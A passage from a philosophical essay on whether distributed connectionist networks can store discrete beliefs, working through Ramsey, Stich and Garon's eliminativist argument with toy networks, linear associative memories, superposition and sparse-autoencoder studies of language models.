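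In the weakest sense, an item is distributed if it extends over many units. This makes networks resistant to damage, since losing one unit removes only a little of each item. But LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains, in its account of the survey, that many representations nobody considers connectionist are also extended. A mental image, for example, is extended if the brain forms it by laying it out across a stretch of cortex. Another sense is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a wide range of things and the ranges overlap. If one unit responds to anything in the left half of a room and another to anything near the door, together they locate an object more precisely than either does alone.

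Van Gelder thought that neither sense captured what was special about distributed storage, and he proposed superposition instead. Two items are superposed if the network uses the same resources to represent both. His later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, notes that feedforward networks normally use one set of weights to represent many associations between inputs and outputs.

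An item can be extended without being superposed on anything. Suppose six input units each have one connection to an output unit, which answers "out of use" if its total is above 1.5. A question about the train sets the first three input units to 1, and a question about the hotel sets the last three to 1. A modeller stores the fact about the train by giving the first three connections a weight of 1 each, and the fact about the hotel by doing the same with the last three. Each question then produces a total of 3. If one connection breaks, the total for its question falls to 2 and the answer is still right. Setting the first three weights to 0 deletes the train fact and leaves the hotel total at 3.

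Both facts in this network are stored in a distributed way, and deleting either one leaves the other intact. But they share only the output unit, so the network does not undermine the 1990 argument, which concerns weights that each help store many propositions. If Forster and Saidel's network resembles the one with six connections, Ramsey is right to reject it as a counterexample, and Egan is also right that a distributed representation can be added or removed on its own.

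The abstract of *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* suggests more sharing than that, since it concerns representations encoded by the same units and connections. But a network can have both shared and separate connections. For example, the train fact could use the first four of the six connections and the hotel fact the last four, so that they share the middle two. The weights would then be 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1. If each question switches on the four input units for its own fact, each total is 6. Without the hotel fact, the hotel question would still get 2 from the shared connections. If the threshold is raised to 3, that isn't enough for an "out of use" answer, so the modeller can still delete the hotel fact without changing the answer about the train.

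Ramsey's description fits this second network well. The two middle connections are shared and add the same amount to both totals, whatever the question. Only the outer connections distinguish the two facts, and each belongs to just one fact. A defender of the network could truthfully say that the two facts overlap and that either can be removed without the other, but no single connection would support both claims.

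### How much sharing is enough

Van Gelder recognised that superposition comes in degrees. Some resources may serve all the items and others only a few, and the amount of sharing depends on what one counts as a resource. Networks also differ in how many items they can hold. A Hopfield network, which stores its memories in the weights between all its units, can hold fewer than a fifth as many memories as it has units.

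So "truly distributed" needs a threshold, which can't be total sharing because Network A would not meet it. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight of its input units and "Fish have scales" switches on six, with two in common. The two sentences therefore use 32 and 24 of the weights into the hidden units, and share 8. All sixteen sentences use those 8 weights, the 4 weights to the output and the 5 biases, so 17 of the network's 73 weights and biases contribute to every judgment.

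A more reasonable threshold is that no weight should be used for only one item. Network A passes this test, because every weight it uses for one of the sixteen sentences is also used for at least four others. Eight of its weights are not used for any sentence. They come from the ninth and tenth input units, which hold the first two digits of the predicate code, and those digits are zero for every predicate in the original set.

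Network B, which Ramsey and colleagues trained with the additional sentence "Fish have eggs", does not pass. The code for "have eggs" is 11001000, so it switches on the ninth and tenth input units. Network B therefore uses eight weights for this sentence and for none of the other sixteen.

Nobody would even have to train a new network to add the sentence. Write $w_{i,j}$ for the weight from input unit $i$ to hidden unit $j$. "Fish have scales" switches on the same four input units for fish, plus the eleventh and twelfth. "Fish have eggs" adds the ninth, tenth and thirteenth instead. A modeller can take the finished Network A and choose the eight unused weights so that, for each of the four hidden units,

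$$w_{9,j} + w_{10,j} = w_{11,j} + w_{12,j} - w_{13,j}$$

Every hidden unit then receives the same total for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have scales". The network already outputs "true" for "Fish have scales", so it must also output "true" for "Fish have eggs". Its outputs for the original sixteen sentences don't change, because none of them uses the altered weights. To reverse the output for "Fish have eggs", she can make the sum on the left equal to $w_{11,j} + w_{12,j} + w_{14,j}$. The hidden units then receive the same totals as for "Fish have legs", and the network outputs "false".

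In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues called it "quite senseless" to ask which features of Network B encode the added sentence. That was too strong, because the eight weights are at least part of an answer. Network B's training adjusted other weights too, though, and someone would have to run the network without those eight to find out how much depends on them. The eight weights are also tied to the predicate more than to the proposition, since "Dogs have eggs" would use them as well.

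The example also helps Ramsey because his 1994 dilemma applies to it exactly. The part of the network that a modeller can change for this sentence alone isn't shared with any other training sentence. The weights for fish are shared, but changing them could disrupt the other sentences about fish. Ramsey could give up the comparison with Network B, which was weak evidence anyway, and still rely on Network A, where no stored sentence has its own weights.

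Some experimental evidence also links separable effects to local storage. In a double dissociation, one patient does badly at one task and much better at another, while a second patient shows the reverse. Many neuropsychologists infer that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain. Martha Farah challenged this inference in 1994 with connectionist networks that produced such patterns when damaged, even though she took their storage to be distributed. According to LibreTexts, David Medler, Michael Dawson and Alan Kingstone replied in 2005 that she had assumed the storage was distributed without looking inside the networks. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out how local each unit's function was, and then removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the damage from removing it.

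Their result supports Ramsey's suspicion that a network with separable items probably isn't as distributed as it seems, but it comes from one network and one kind of intervention. Removing a hidden unit takes away part of everything that passes through it, so removing units is bound to produce specific effects mainly where storage is local. This method can't show whether an item spread over all sixteen units could be subtracted from their weights while leaving the other items intact.

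### The risk of winning by definition

The claim that distributed features are not discrete is harder to assess, because it may be true by definition. Ramsey and colleagues introduced the term "widely distributed" in 1990 for networks in which "it is not possible to isolate the representation of particular propositions". On that definition, no network could be a counterexample, because a network in which someone isolated a proposition would not count as widely distributed.

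The 1990 thesis would then be trivial. It would be only the claim that if nothing in human memory can be isolated as a particular belief, then human memory contains no discrete beliefs, which is obvious without a neural network. The interesting question would be whether any real network is widely distributed in this sense. Network A would no longer be an uncontroversial example, because showing that it qualified would require proof that its weights contain no hidden discrete encoding, and Ramsey and colleagues admitted they had no such proof.

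However, they didn't always write this way. When they compared the two networks, they described distribution as each weight carrying information about many propositions and each proposition's information being scattered. They then inferred that the network has no distinct parts for individual propositions. Their description doesn't mention isolation, so this conclusion is not true by definition and could be wrong. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder likewise first defines distribution as the representation of multiple contents over the same space, then argues that distributed schemes are incompatible with symbolic ones, which he presents as a controversial result. In *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990), he reports that many people assumed the opposite and treated distribution as a detail of how symbols are implemented.

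Ramsey can therefore avoid triviality by adopting superposition as his definition. But his claim about shared features then needs an argument, because some sharing is harmless. Many older models represent a concept as a set of features, and the same feature belongs to many concepts. Even in the semantic networks that Ramsey and colleagues used as their standard example of discrete storage, every proposition about cats uses the same node for cats. They would correctly reply that each proposition also has its own node, so the problem must be that a proposition has no part of its own, rather than that it shares parts with others.

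The earlier example with two connections was such a case. Each weight stored part of the train fact and part of the hotel fact, but the hotel fact made no difference to the answer about the train. Ramsey has two good replies to this example.

One worry is that the division into two facts may exist only in the modeller's description of the network. The network contains the weights 5 and −1, which can be written as the sum of two pairs of numbers in infinitely many ways. Only one of these divisions makes each fact irrelevant to the other question, but any two weights can be divided this way if the two questions have suitably different input codes, so finding such a division reveals nothing special about this network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the more general worry that if the rules for matching an abstract description to a physical system are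 too lax, they may allow too many claims about what the system represents.

The other reply is that the two facts share their weights only in a superficial sense. One can describe the two weights by their average, which is 2, and half their difference, which is 3. The train fact fixes the average, and the hotel fact fixes half the difference. Each fact then has its own number, as it would in a localist network, and the sharing came from the choice of which numbers to write down. Researchers who study the insides of large networks recognise a similar problem. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research notes from Anthropic, an AI company, distinguishes two serious ideas of distributed representation, composition and superposition, from a third that it calls trivial, which comes merely from viewing a network's activity as a vector space.

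This suggests a better definition than any in the 1990 paper. A set of items is truly distributed if no such redescription can give every item a number of its own. In a single layer of weights, this happens whenever there are more items than independent directions in the inputs. Network A meets this condition because it stores sixteen sentences in six dimensions. Its input digits come in pairs, and six numbers can specify any sentence, three for the animal and three for the pairs that make up the predicate. The two-connection network doesn't meet the condition, because it stores two facts in two dimensions.

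The definition doesn't mention deletion or causal activity, so Ramsey can use it without assuming what he wants to prove. It also lets others check his criticism of Forster and Saidel by counting the items in their network and the dimensions available to them. But it doesn't show that items packed together in this way can never act separately. They must interfere with one another to some extent, but a fact might interfere with many others and still not affect a particular answer. If that happens, his dilemma fails on the side that says distributed features are not discrete.

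### Whether storing a sentence makes networks alike

Forster and Saidel also criticized the 1990 paper's treatment of projectable predicates, and Ramsey largely conceded this point. "Is made of copper" is projectable because if several copper wires conduct electricity, that is a reason to expect the next one to conduct it too. "Is in this drawer" is not projectable, because the things in a drawer have nothing in common that would let us infer from some of them what the rest are like.

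In common sense and in older psychological models, "believes that dogs have fur" picks out a kind, as "is made of copper" does. A psychologist working with a semantic network might assume that anyone told that the policeman arrested the hippie will, with a certain probability, remember it. The people who remember it may differ in every other way, but they form a kind in the theory. Ramsey and colleagues argued that connectionists can't treat believers this way, because the networks that store "Dogs have fur" are, in connectionist terms, only "a chaotically disjunctive set". Jerry Fodor had suggested this version of the argument to them.

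One simple difficulty is that every network that uses the same input code and stores "Dogs have fur" has an output above .9 when the input is 11000011 00001111. That description refers only to units and their activity, and it is true of all these networks despite the many differences between their weights. Some of those differences are trivial. Reordering Network A's four hidden units, along with all their connections, gives 24 arrangements of the weights that behave identically.

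A real kind should support further predictions, as copper does, and this feature seems to do so, although one could object that it just restates the fact that the network gives the right answer. The prediction about the policeman and the hippie has a direct counterpart for networks. If a modeller trains a network of this type on a sentence until it meets the criterion, the network will answer that sentence correctly afterwards. Whatever makes the first generalisation lawlike seems to make the second lawlike too. Egan's point about levels also applies, since the structures that make up a higher-level kind often look arbitrary from the standpoint of the lower-level science.

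Ramsey wrote in 1994 that he was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel about projectability, and he offered a revised account of what he and his colleagues should have said. The abstract does not include that account. The natural retreat would be to accept that networks storing the same sentence share a projectable feature, and to deny only that this feature is a discrete state that can cause one inference and play no part in another. All these networks could share a disposition to answer "true" to "Dogs have fur" without that disposition being such a state.

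Such a concession would leave the 1990 argument with only one of its two routes to the conclusion. The argument about projectability concerns whether different networks, or different people, are alike when they believe the same proposition. The argument about Clouseau concerns which of a single network's stored propositions produced an answer. Neither depends on the other. Two people might each have a discrete state for the fact about the train, even if the two states shared nothing except what they do. Equally, all networks trained on that fact might obey the same laws even if none of them stored it separately from the fact about the hotel. Ramsey could therefore agree with his critics about kinds and still deny that a distributed network has beliefs, as long as he was right that propositions stored in the same weights can't act separately.

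## Whether propositions can share weights and still act separately

A linear associative memory is a good test of this last claim of Ramsey's. It is one of the oldest kinds of neural network, and Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson both described it in 1972. It has no hidden units and no squeezing function, so one can work out by hand what each stored item contributes. The memory below is an illustration, not Forster and Saidel's network.

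### A memory with four weights

Four input units feed one output unit, which adds up what it receives. Each question Clouseau might ask sets the input units to its own pattern, called a key, and the output is the strength of the answer "out of use". To store a fact, the modeller multiplies its key by the value she wants the memory to return, and adds the result to the weights. She stores the fact about the train with the value 1 under the key (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. Clouseau is less sure about the hotel, so she stores that fact with the value 0.5 under the key (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. (Halving the numbers gives each key a length of 1.) The weights are then

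$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,1,1) + 0.5\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,1,-1) = (0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0.75,\ 0.25)$$

Each key retrieves its own value. The train question gives half of 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25, which is 1, and the hotel question gives half of 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.25, which is 0.5. To delete the hotel fact, the modeller subtracts from the weights what she added to store it. Every weight changes to 0.5. The train answer is still 1, and the hotel answer falls to 0.

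This works because the two keys are perpendicular. Suppose she now adds a fact about the ferry to the two-item memory, with the value 1 under the key (1, 1, 1, −1)/2. The weights become (1.25, 0.75, 1.25, −0.25), and the train question returns 1.5 instead of 1. The extra 0.5 is crosstalk, which is interference from one stored item in the answer for another. The general rule is that an item's effect on a question is its value times the overlap between its key and the question's key:

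$$\text{answer}(p) = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the key the memory receives, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of item $i$. The overlap $k_i \cdot p$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two keys. It is 1 if the keys are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The ferry key has an overlap of 0.5 with each of the others, so the answers break down as follows.

| Question | From the train fact | From the hotel fact | From the ferry fact | Answer |
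|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hotel | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ferry | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |

The output is a sum, so the order of counting doesn't change the contributions. When Clouseau asks about the train, the ferry fact is active and the hotel fact is inert, although both contribute to every weight.

The amount of crosstalk also depends on how the modeller stores the items. *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Penn's lecture slides on a 1990 paper by Smolensky, gives two conditions for recovering items that have been added together. With Hebbian learning, which adds together each key times its value, the keys must be perpendicular and of length 1. With Widrow-Hoff learning, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, the keys need only be linearly independent, meaning that no key is a sum of multiples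 of the others. The three keys here meet the weaker condition, and error correction would lead to the weights (0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 0), which return exactly 1, 0.5 and 1.

However, error correction makes it harder to say what belongs to each item. Before the modeller stored anything about the ferry, the overlaps already made the memory return 0.75 for the ferry question. If she had wanted 0.75, error correction would have changed nothing, and the memory would have "stored" the ferry fact without adding anything for it. Backpropagation also corrects errors, and Network A classified "Cats have legs" as true without being trained on that sentence. So the accounting in the table holds for a memory built by adding items, but may not hold for a trained network.

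### More facts than weights

The memory with three facts is not yet an answer to Ramsey, because its four weights can be redescribed so that each fact has a number of its own. On the strict definition suggested earlier, storage is distributed only if no such redescription exists. The modeller therefore adds two more facts, each with the value 1. One is about a bridge, under the key (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, and the other is about the telephone, under the key (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Storing all five by simple addition gives the weights (2.25, 0.75, 0.25, −0.25). There are now too many facts for each to have its own number, and every weight contains part of every fact. The table shows what happens when she deletes the hotel fact.

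| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hotel | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ferry | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Bridge | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Telephone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hotel fact makes no difference to three of the other four answers. An item can therefore be active for some questions and inert for others even when storage is distributed by the strict definition. This is a counterexample to the claim that whatever is distributed can't also be discrete, which one side of Ramsey's dilemma depends on.

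The separation is far from perfect, though. Deleting the hotel fact weakens the answer about the ferry. The hotel question still returns 0.5, the same as when the memory held only the train and hotel facts, so nobody could tell from that answer that the fact had been deleted. Henry's forgetting was cleaner. Egan thought people might lose small groups of beliefs together, but the beliefs in each group depend on one another, whereas crosstalk affects any facts with similar keys.

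The overlaps in this memory are large because it has only four input units. Memories with more units have room for many keys that are almost perpendicular. Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, simulated memories of 1,024 items under keys of 1,024 numbers each, and deleted items one at a time. They gave some keys a shared topic structure, to imitate how facts about similar subjects have similar keys. With those keys, a deletion changed the typical remaining answer by 1.8 per cent, but the answer for the most similar key by 16 per cent on average. No change was large enough to make the memory retrieve the wrong item. The size of each change was the deleted item's strength times the overlap, as the rule requires.

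Abdulla and colleagues point out that the overlap between related keys is useful as well as harmful, because it lets the memory answer a paraphrase that nobody stored. Removing all crosstalk would also remove this ability. The items in a memory that generalises in this way therefore have effects that are only partly separate.

Crosstalk also limits how many items a memory can hold. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies memories with $d$ input and $d$ output units, in which each key should retrieve a target pattern. A retrieval is correct if the right target scores higher than every other target. For $n$ random pairs, some choice of weights gets every retrieval right if $d^2$ is more than about $2n \log n$, and none does if it is less. Simple addition needs $d^2$ to be about $8n \log n$. These results are for very large memories,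 but as a rough guide, a memory with 1,000 input units could hold about 13,000 pairs with simple addition and about 46,000 with the best choice of weights. At most 1,000 keys can be perpendicular to one another, so crosstalk is unavoidable in both cases, but every item can still be retrieved.

### Whether the items are only bookkeeping

The most serious objection to these examples, which also applied to the network with two connections, is that the division into facts may exist only in the modeller's description. For instance, the two-item weights (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25) are also the sum of (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0, 0.25).

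The reply is that one way of dividing the weights fits the keys the memory actually receives better than the others. Suppose it receives only the train key and the hotel key. On the rival division, the train question gets 0.75 from one pattern and 0.25 from the other, and the hotel question gets 0.75 from one and −0.25 from the other. Both patterns are active every time, and deleting either one would change both answers. Only the division into a train fact and a hotel fact makes each answer depend on a single item. This depends on how the memory responds to its inputs, not on the modeller's notes. The two keys are also linearly independent, so no other amounts of them add up to the same weights.

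The reply works less well for the memory with five facts. The ferry key is half the sum of the train, hotel and bridge keys, minus half the telephone key. A modeller could therefore produce the same four weights, and so the same answers, without storing a ferry fact. She would store the train and bridge facts with the value 1.5, the hotel fact with the value 1 and the telephone fact with the value 0.5. Even someone who knew the weights and all five keys couldn't tell whether the ferry fact had been stored.

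The same holds for any memory that is a sum of known patterns. The weights fix the amount of each pattern only if the patterns are linearly independent, and then the weights can be redescribed so that each item has its own number. The strict definition therefore gives Ramsey a mathematical version of his dilemma. He can say that each item has its own number if the weights settle how much of each is present, and that the division into items is arbitrary if there are too many items for that.

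Abdulla and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping a register next to the weights that lists the key, value and strength of every item. To delete an item, they look up its entry and subtract exactly what is recorded there. This is adequate for engineering, but a follower of Ramsey could say that the facts are discrete only in the register. Without a register, they would have to work out what to subtract, for example by querying the memory with the hotel question and subtracting the output. With the five facts, this would remove twice as much as it should, because half of that output comes from the ferry fact.

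One solution is to restrict what counts as a stored item, so that each of the five facts is either in the memory at its full value or absent. Each of the 32 possible combinations then gives a different set of weights, so we can tell from the weights which facts are present. For instance, the train question returns 1.5. The train fact can supply only 1 or 0, and the only other fact that affects this question is the ferry fact, so both must be present. The rival description fails because it needs the train fact to supply some other amount.

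Ramsey could object that this calculation is just another redescription, in which the ferry fact has its own number after all. But if any calculation from the weights counts as a redescription, an item will have its own number in every network where there is a fact about whether it is stored. The claim that distributed items are never discrete would then be true by definition. In large memories, even a linear redescription stretches the meaning of "local". A memory with 1,000 input and 1,000 output units has a million weights, enough to determine the amounts of far more than 46,000 items if one knows their keys and targets. Each item could then have its own number, but calculating it would generally require weights from all over the network. Ramsey and colleagues introduced the term "widely distributed" for storage scattered in this way.

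The restriction to whole facts is artificial, since beliefs come in degrees and nothing requires a trained network's items to be whole. A more natural restriction is sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many possible items are active at a time. Researchers use sparsity to explain how trained networks store many items in few units.

### Superposition in trained networks

The relevant experiments concern a network's patterns of activity rather than its weights, but the geometry is the same. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that part of a network responds to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treated each feature as a direction in the space of possible activity patterns. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows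 exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units if it can tolerate some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

To see whether training produces it, they trained small networks to represent five features of varying importance in only two dimensions. The networks had to reconstruct all five features from those two numbers, using an output function that turns negative totals into zero. When the features were usually present together, a network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

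Features in the pentagon can interfere with one another. Let the corners be numbered 1 to 5 in order. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31. The other two readings are negative and become zero. A suitable bias can remove the false 0.31s, so the network does well when features appear alone. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1 and feature 2 is absent, their directions largely cancel. The readings for features 1 and 3 are then only 0.19 each, while the reading for feature 2 is 0.62. This activity is identical to the activity for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62.

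The bookkeeping objection thus applies to patterns of activity as well as to weights. Someone who sees only the two numbers can't tell whether features 1 and 3 are present or feature 2 is. Feature 2 is the sparser explanation, and it is usually the right guess if features seldom occur together. The general principle, which mathematicians study as compressed sensing, is that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a short summary if one knows that most of the numbers are zero.

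Elhage and colleagues also found that networks can do at least some computation with features in superposition, such as calculating absolute values, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their toy networks are about as small as Network A but support the opposite conclusion, that training can produce shared storage in which individual items still have effects of their own, as long as few of them occur at once.

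### Splitting activity into sparse features

In a large trained network, nobody knows the features in advance. Elhage and colleagues noticed that it's hard even to say what would make a list of features correct. "Cat" and "car" seem to be two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures, but either pair can describe the same activity. Sparsity is a possible reason to prefer the first pair, because describing a picture of a cat with no car takes only one item from that pair but both items from the other.

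A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to real networks. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activity of the network under study from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, e_i$$

Here $h$ is the activity, $b$ is a fixed starting pattern, $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. If networks have one correct list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same list, even if they start from different random weights.

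*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to changes in the random seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, but it compared only two seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if both their input and output directions were similar enough. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, they shared only 30 per cent. Many unshared features still had clear interpretations, so they weren't just noise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a list of such features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation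 space" and shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

Other work also casts doubt on the idea of a single list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained autoencoders on the dictionaries of other autoencoders and found that features from a large dictionary were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not the basic units that some researchers had hoped for. According to Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, many concepts lie on curved surfaces rather than along separate directions. An autoencoder can capture such a surface with a small group of features that together span it or with many features that each cover one patch, and neither way is more correct.

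The most detailed study of seeds is more favourable to the idea that some divisions are real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The autoencoders differed only in their starting weights, and each had a dictionary of 16,384 features. For every feature in one of them, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. On average a feature reappeared about 75 per cent of the time. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer. (The figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and required a match on both sides.)

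Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features from the reconstructed activity made GPT-2 much worse at predicting the next word, while removing four times as many unstable ones did little harm. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation and similar surface details. This counts against the bookkeeping objection, because an arbitrary way of dividing up the activity would be unlikely to recur across runs or to line up with what affects the model's output.

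As a check, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2, and the share of stable features fell sharply. The usual automatic method for describing features still gave many of the untrained network's features good scores, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature is real. Reappearance is better evidence, though whether a feature counts as stable depends partly on how similar two directions must be to be treated as the same.

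Individual unstable features seldom reappear, but as a group they occupy nearly the same region of the activity space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each autoencoder learns a different set of directions within one shared region, and they reproduced the effect with artificial data. They created 80 features that pointed in varied directions and 20 that were confined to a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Unstable features in real models may not all arise this way, but where they do, the bookkeeping objection holds for the individual directions and not for the region that contains them.

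The type of autoencoder also matters. One older design left only 0.3 per cent of its features unstable in the same layer, but it rebuilt the activity less accurately. More training helped the standard design only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of its features were still unstable after ten billion words and word fragments. The features a researcher finds therefore depend on both the tool and the structure of the network. The tool's effect is considerable, and it is largest for details that make little difference to the output.

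### Features and propositions

So far, these results concern features rather than beliefs. The features that Paulo and Belrose found in both of their runs included one for percent signs and one for adverbs of frequency, such as "often". A percent sign isn't true or false, though an active feature might at most count as a small claim about the present input, for instance that it contains a percent sign. A belief that dogs have fur involves at least two concepts and a relation between them, and a network could have a stable feature for dogs and another for fur without storing anything about whether dogs have fur.

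"The butler accused the maid" and "The maid accused the butler" involve the same people and the same act, so a network that simply added up features for the butler, the maid and accusing would produce the same pattern for both. Smolensky (1990) proposed combining each item with its role before adding, so that one sum contains the butler as accuser and the other contains him as accused. His condition for recovering the parts is the same one that governs crosstalk in an associative memory. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, cites evidence that trained networks acquire a looser version of this ability. They track roles and the items that fill them in parts of the activity space that aren't always equivalent to separate memory slots, so the independence of role and item comes in degrees. If propositions in such networks are built from these combinations,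 their separateness will probably come in degrees too.

Features also don't last as long as standing beliefs. A sparse autoencoder splits up the activity at a given moment, so the 1990 objection that beliefs outlast patterns of activity applies to its features too. Anything that lasts must be in the weights. An associative memory therefore models a stored proposition more closely than a list of features does, because its items are associations. The question about the train is one pattern, the answer is another, and the fact is the link between them. Abdulla and colleagues build their items this way, with a key made from words such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and a value made from the answer.

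Barnfield and colleagues cite several studies in which layers of trained language models behave like memories of this kind, and some methods for editing a model's facts treat them that way. If that is right, the rule about overlapping keys also applies inside large models, at least approximately, and a fact's influence on an answer should depend on how closely the question resembles the one under which the model stored the fact. To establish this, a researcher would have to change the association in the weights and see which answers change, since finding stable features would not be enough.

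## What small feedforward networks can show about connectionism

The 1990 argument and Forster and Saidel's reply each rely on one very simple network. Many readers doubt that such small networks can settle much about human memory. Their objection, which can be called the small-network objection, is that results from tiny three-layer feedforward networks do not carry over to connectionist systems in general. How serious this objection is depends on what one takes a small network to show.

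### Claims of different strength

The weakest conclusion one might draw from Network A is that some networks answer questions correctly without containing anything like separate beliefs. A stronger conclusion is that networks typically or, in a stricter version, always lack separate beliefs if they meet the three 1990 conditions: their encoding is widely distributed, their hidden units have no symbolic reading, and they are used as models of cognition itself. The strongest conclusion is that no connectionist system has separate beliefs.

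| Claim | Effect of one trained network without separate beliefs | Effect of one network with separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Some networks lack them | proves it | none |
| Networks that meet the 1990 conditions typically lack them | weak support | little, since the network may be unusual |
| Networks that meet the 1990 conditions always lack them | weak support | refutes it, if the network meets the conditions |
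| All connectionist systems lack them | almost none | refutes it |

Ramsey and colleagues never claim that all connectionist models rule out belief. They accept that some localist networks are compatible with beliefs, and they aim only to convince the reader about "a significant class of connectionist models". Stich kept the claim limited in 1991, when he wrote of "certain sorts" of models. A critic who objects that connectionism is much broader than Network A is therefore attacking a position that none of the three held.

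Ramsey, Stich and Garon conclude, though, that no model in their chosen class contains discrete, meaningful states that play a causal role in some episodes and not in others. One counterexample can refute that conclusion, which is why Forster and Saidel thought a single network worth building.

The table is also correct only if Network A has no separate beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues admitted they could not rule out a hidden discrete encoding, so the evidence from their network makes even the weakest claim only probable.

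Eliminativism requires that the networks that best model human memory lack separate beliefs, and none of these claims shows that they do. Pocket calculators have no beliefs either, and nobody draws conclusions about people from that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the objection, the 1990 paper has not shown that beliefs must be absent from networks adequate for human cognition. Network A is obviously not adequate. It is small, with no feedback and only one hidden layer, and its task is very regular. Each shortcoming matters to the argument only if fixing it might also bring back separate beliefs.

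### Size

Ramsey and colleagues credit Daniel Dennett, among others, with the objection that their models will not scale up. According to this objection, it may be easy to teach a network fifteen or twenty propositions, but nobody will ever train one to recognise a few thousand, let alone a few hundred thousand. Large language models answer questions about far more facts than that, so the prediction has failed for neural networks in general. But these models have many layers, so their success doesn't show that a network built like Network A would scale.

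Another worry about size is that a small network may have to share storage where a larger one would not. Network A has ten true sentences to learn and only four hidden units, so the modellers' choice of size ruled out a separate hidden unit for each truth before training began.

With ten hidden units, the network could have stored the ten true sentences as a list. The unit for "Dogs have fur" would receive 1 from each of the eight input units that are on in that sentence's code and −1 from each of the other eight if they were on. It would become active if its total exceeded 7.5, and only the exact code for "Dogs have fur" produces a total of 8. Each of the other nine true sentences would have its own unit of the same kind, and the output unit would answer "true" whenever any of the ten was active. Cutting the "Dogs have fur" unit's connection to the output would delete that sentence and leave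 every other answer the same.

This list network is also a three-layer feedforward network, and it classifies all sixteen training sentences correctly. It contains a discrete state for each truth, so having three layers and no loops does not rule out separate storage. The list network would output "false" for the new sentence "Cats have legs", because no unit matches that code, whereas Network A output "true". Training therefore did not produce a list in Network A.

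Adding hidden units to Network A would not make backpropagation build a list either. Larger networks have more room for nearly perpendicular patterns, which reduces crosstalk and makes separate effects easier to achieve. But a network with four hidden units can't show whether training uses that room.

### Feedback

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that feedforward networks lack feedback. Without loops, a network can't account for something as basic as short-term memory. A feedforward network never learns to ignore a recurring stimulus, as even very simple organisms do.

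A feedforward network keeps no trace of what has just happened, which also makes it easier for Ramsey and colleagues to deny that Clouseau could use the train fact on one occasion and the hotel fact on another.

Such a switch is easy to understand if the network keeps a trace of what Clouseau last saw. The associative memory from the previous section that held only the train and hotel facts had weights of 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose it also has feedback connections that carry over the trace, and that the question "Is the butler lying?" sets its four input units to 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. After Clouseau reads a notice about the train, the trace adds 0.5 to the second and fourth input units. After he walks past the closed hotel, it subtracts 0.5 from them.

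| What Clouseau last saw | Input | From the train fact | From the hotel fact | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The notice about the train | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
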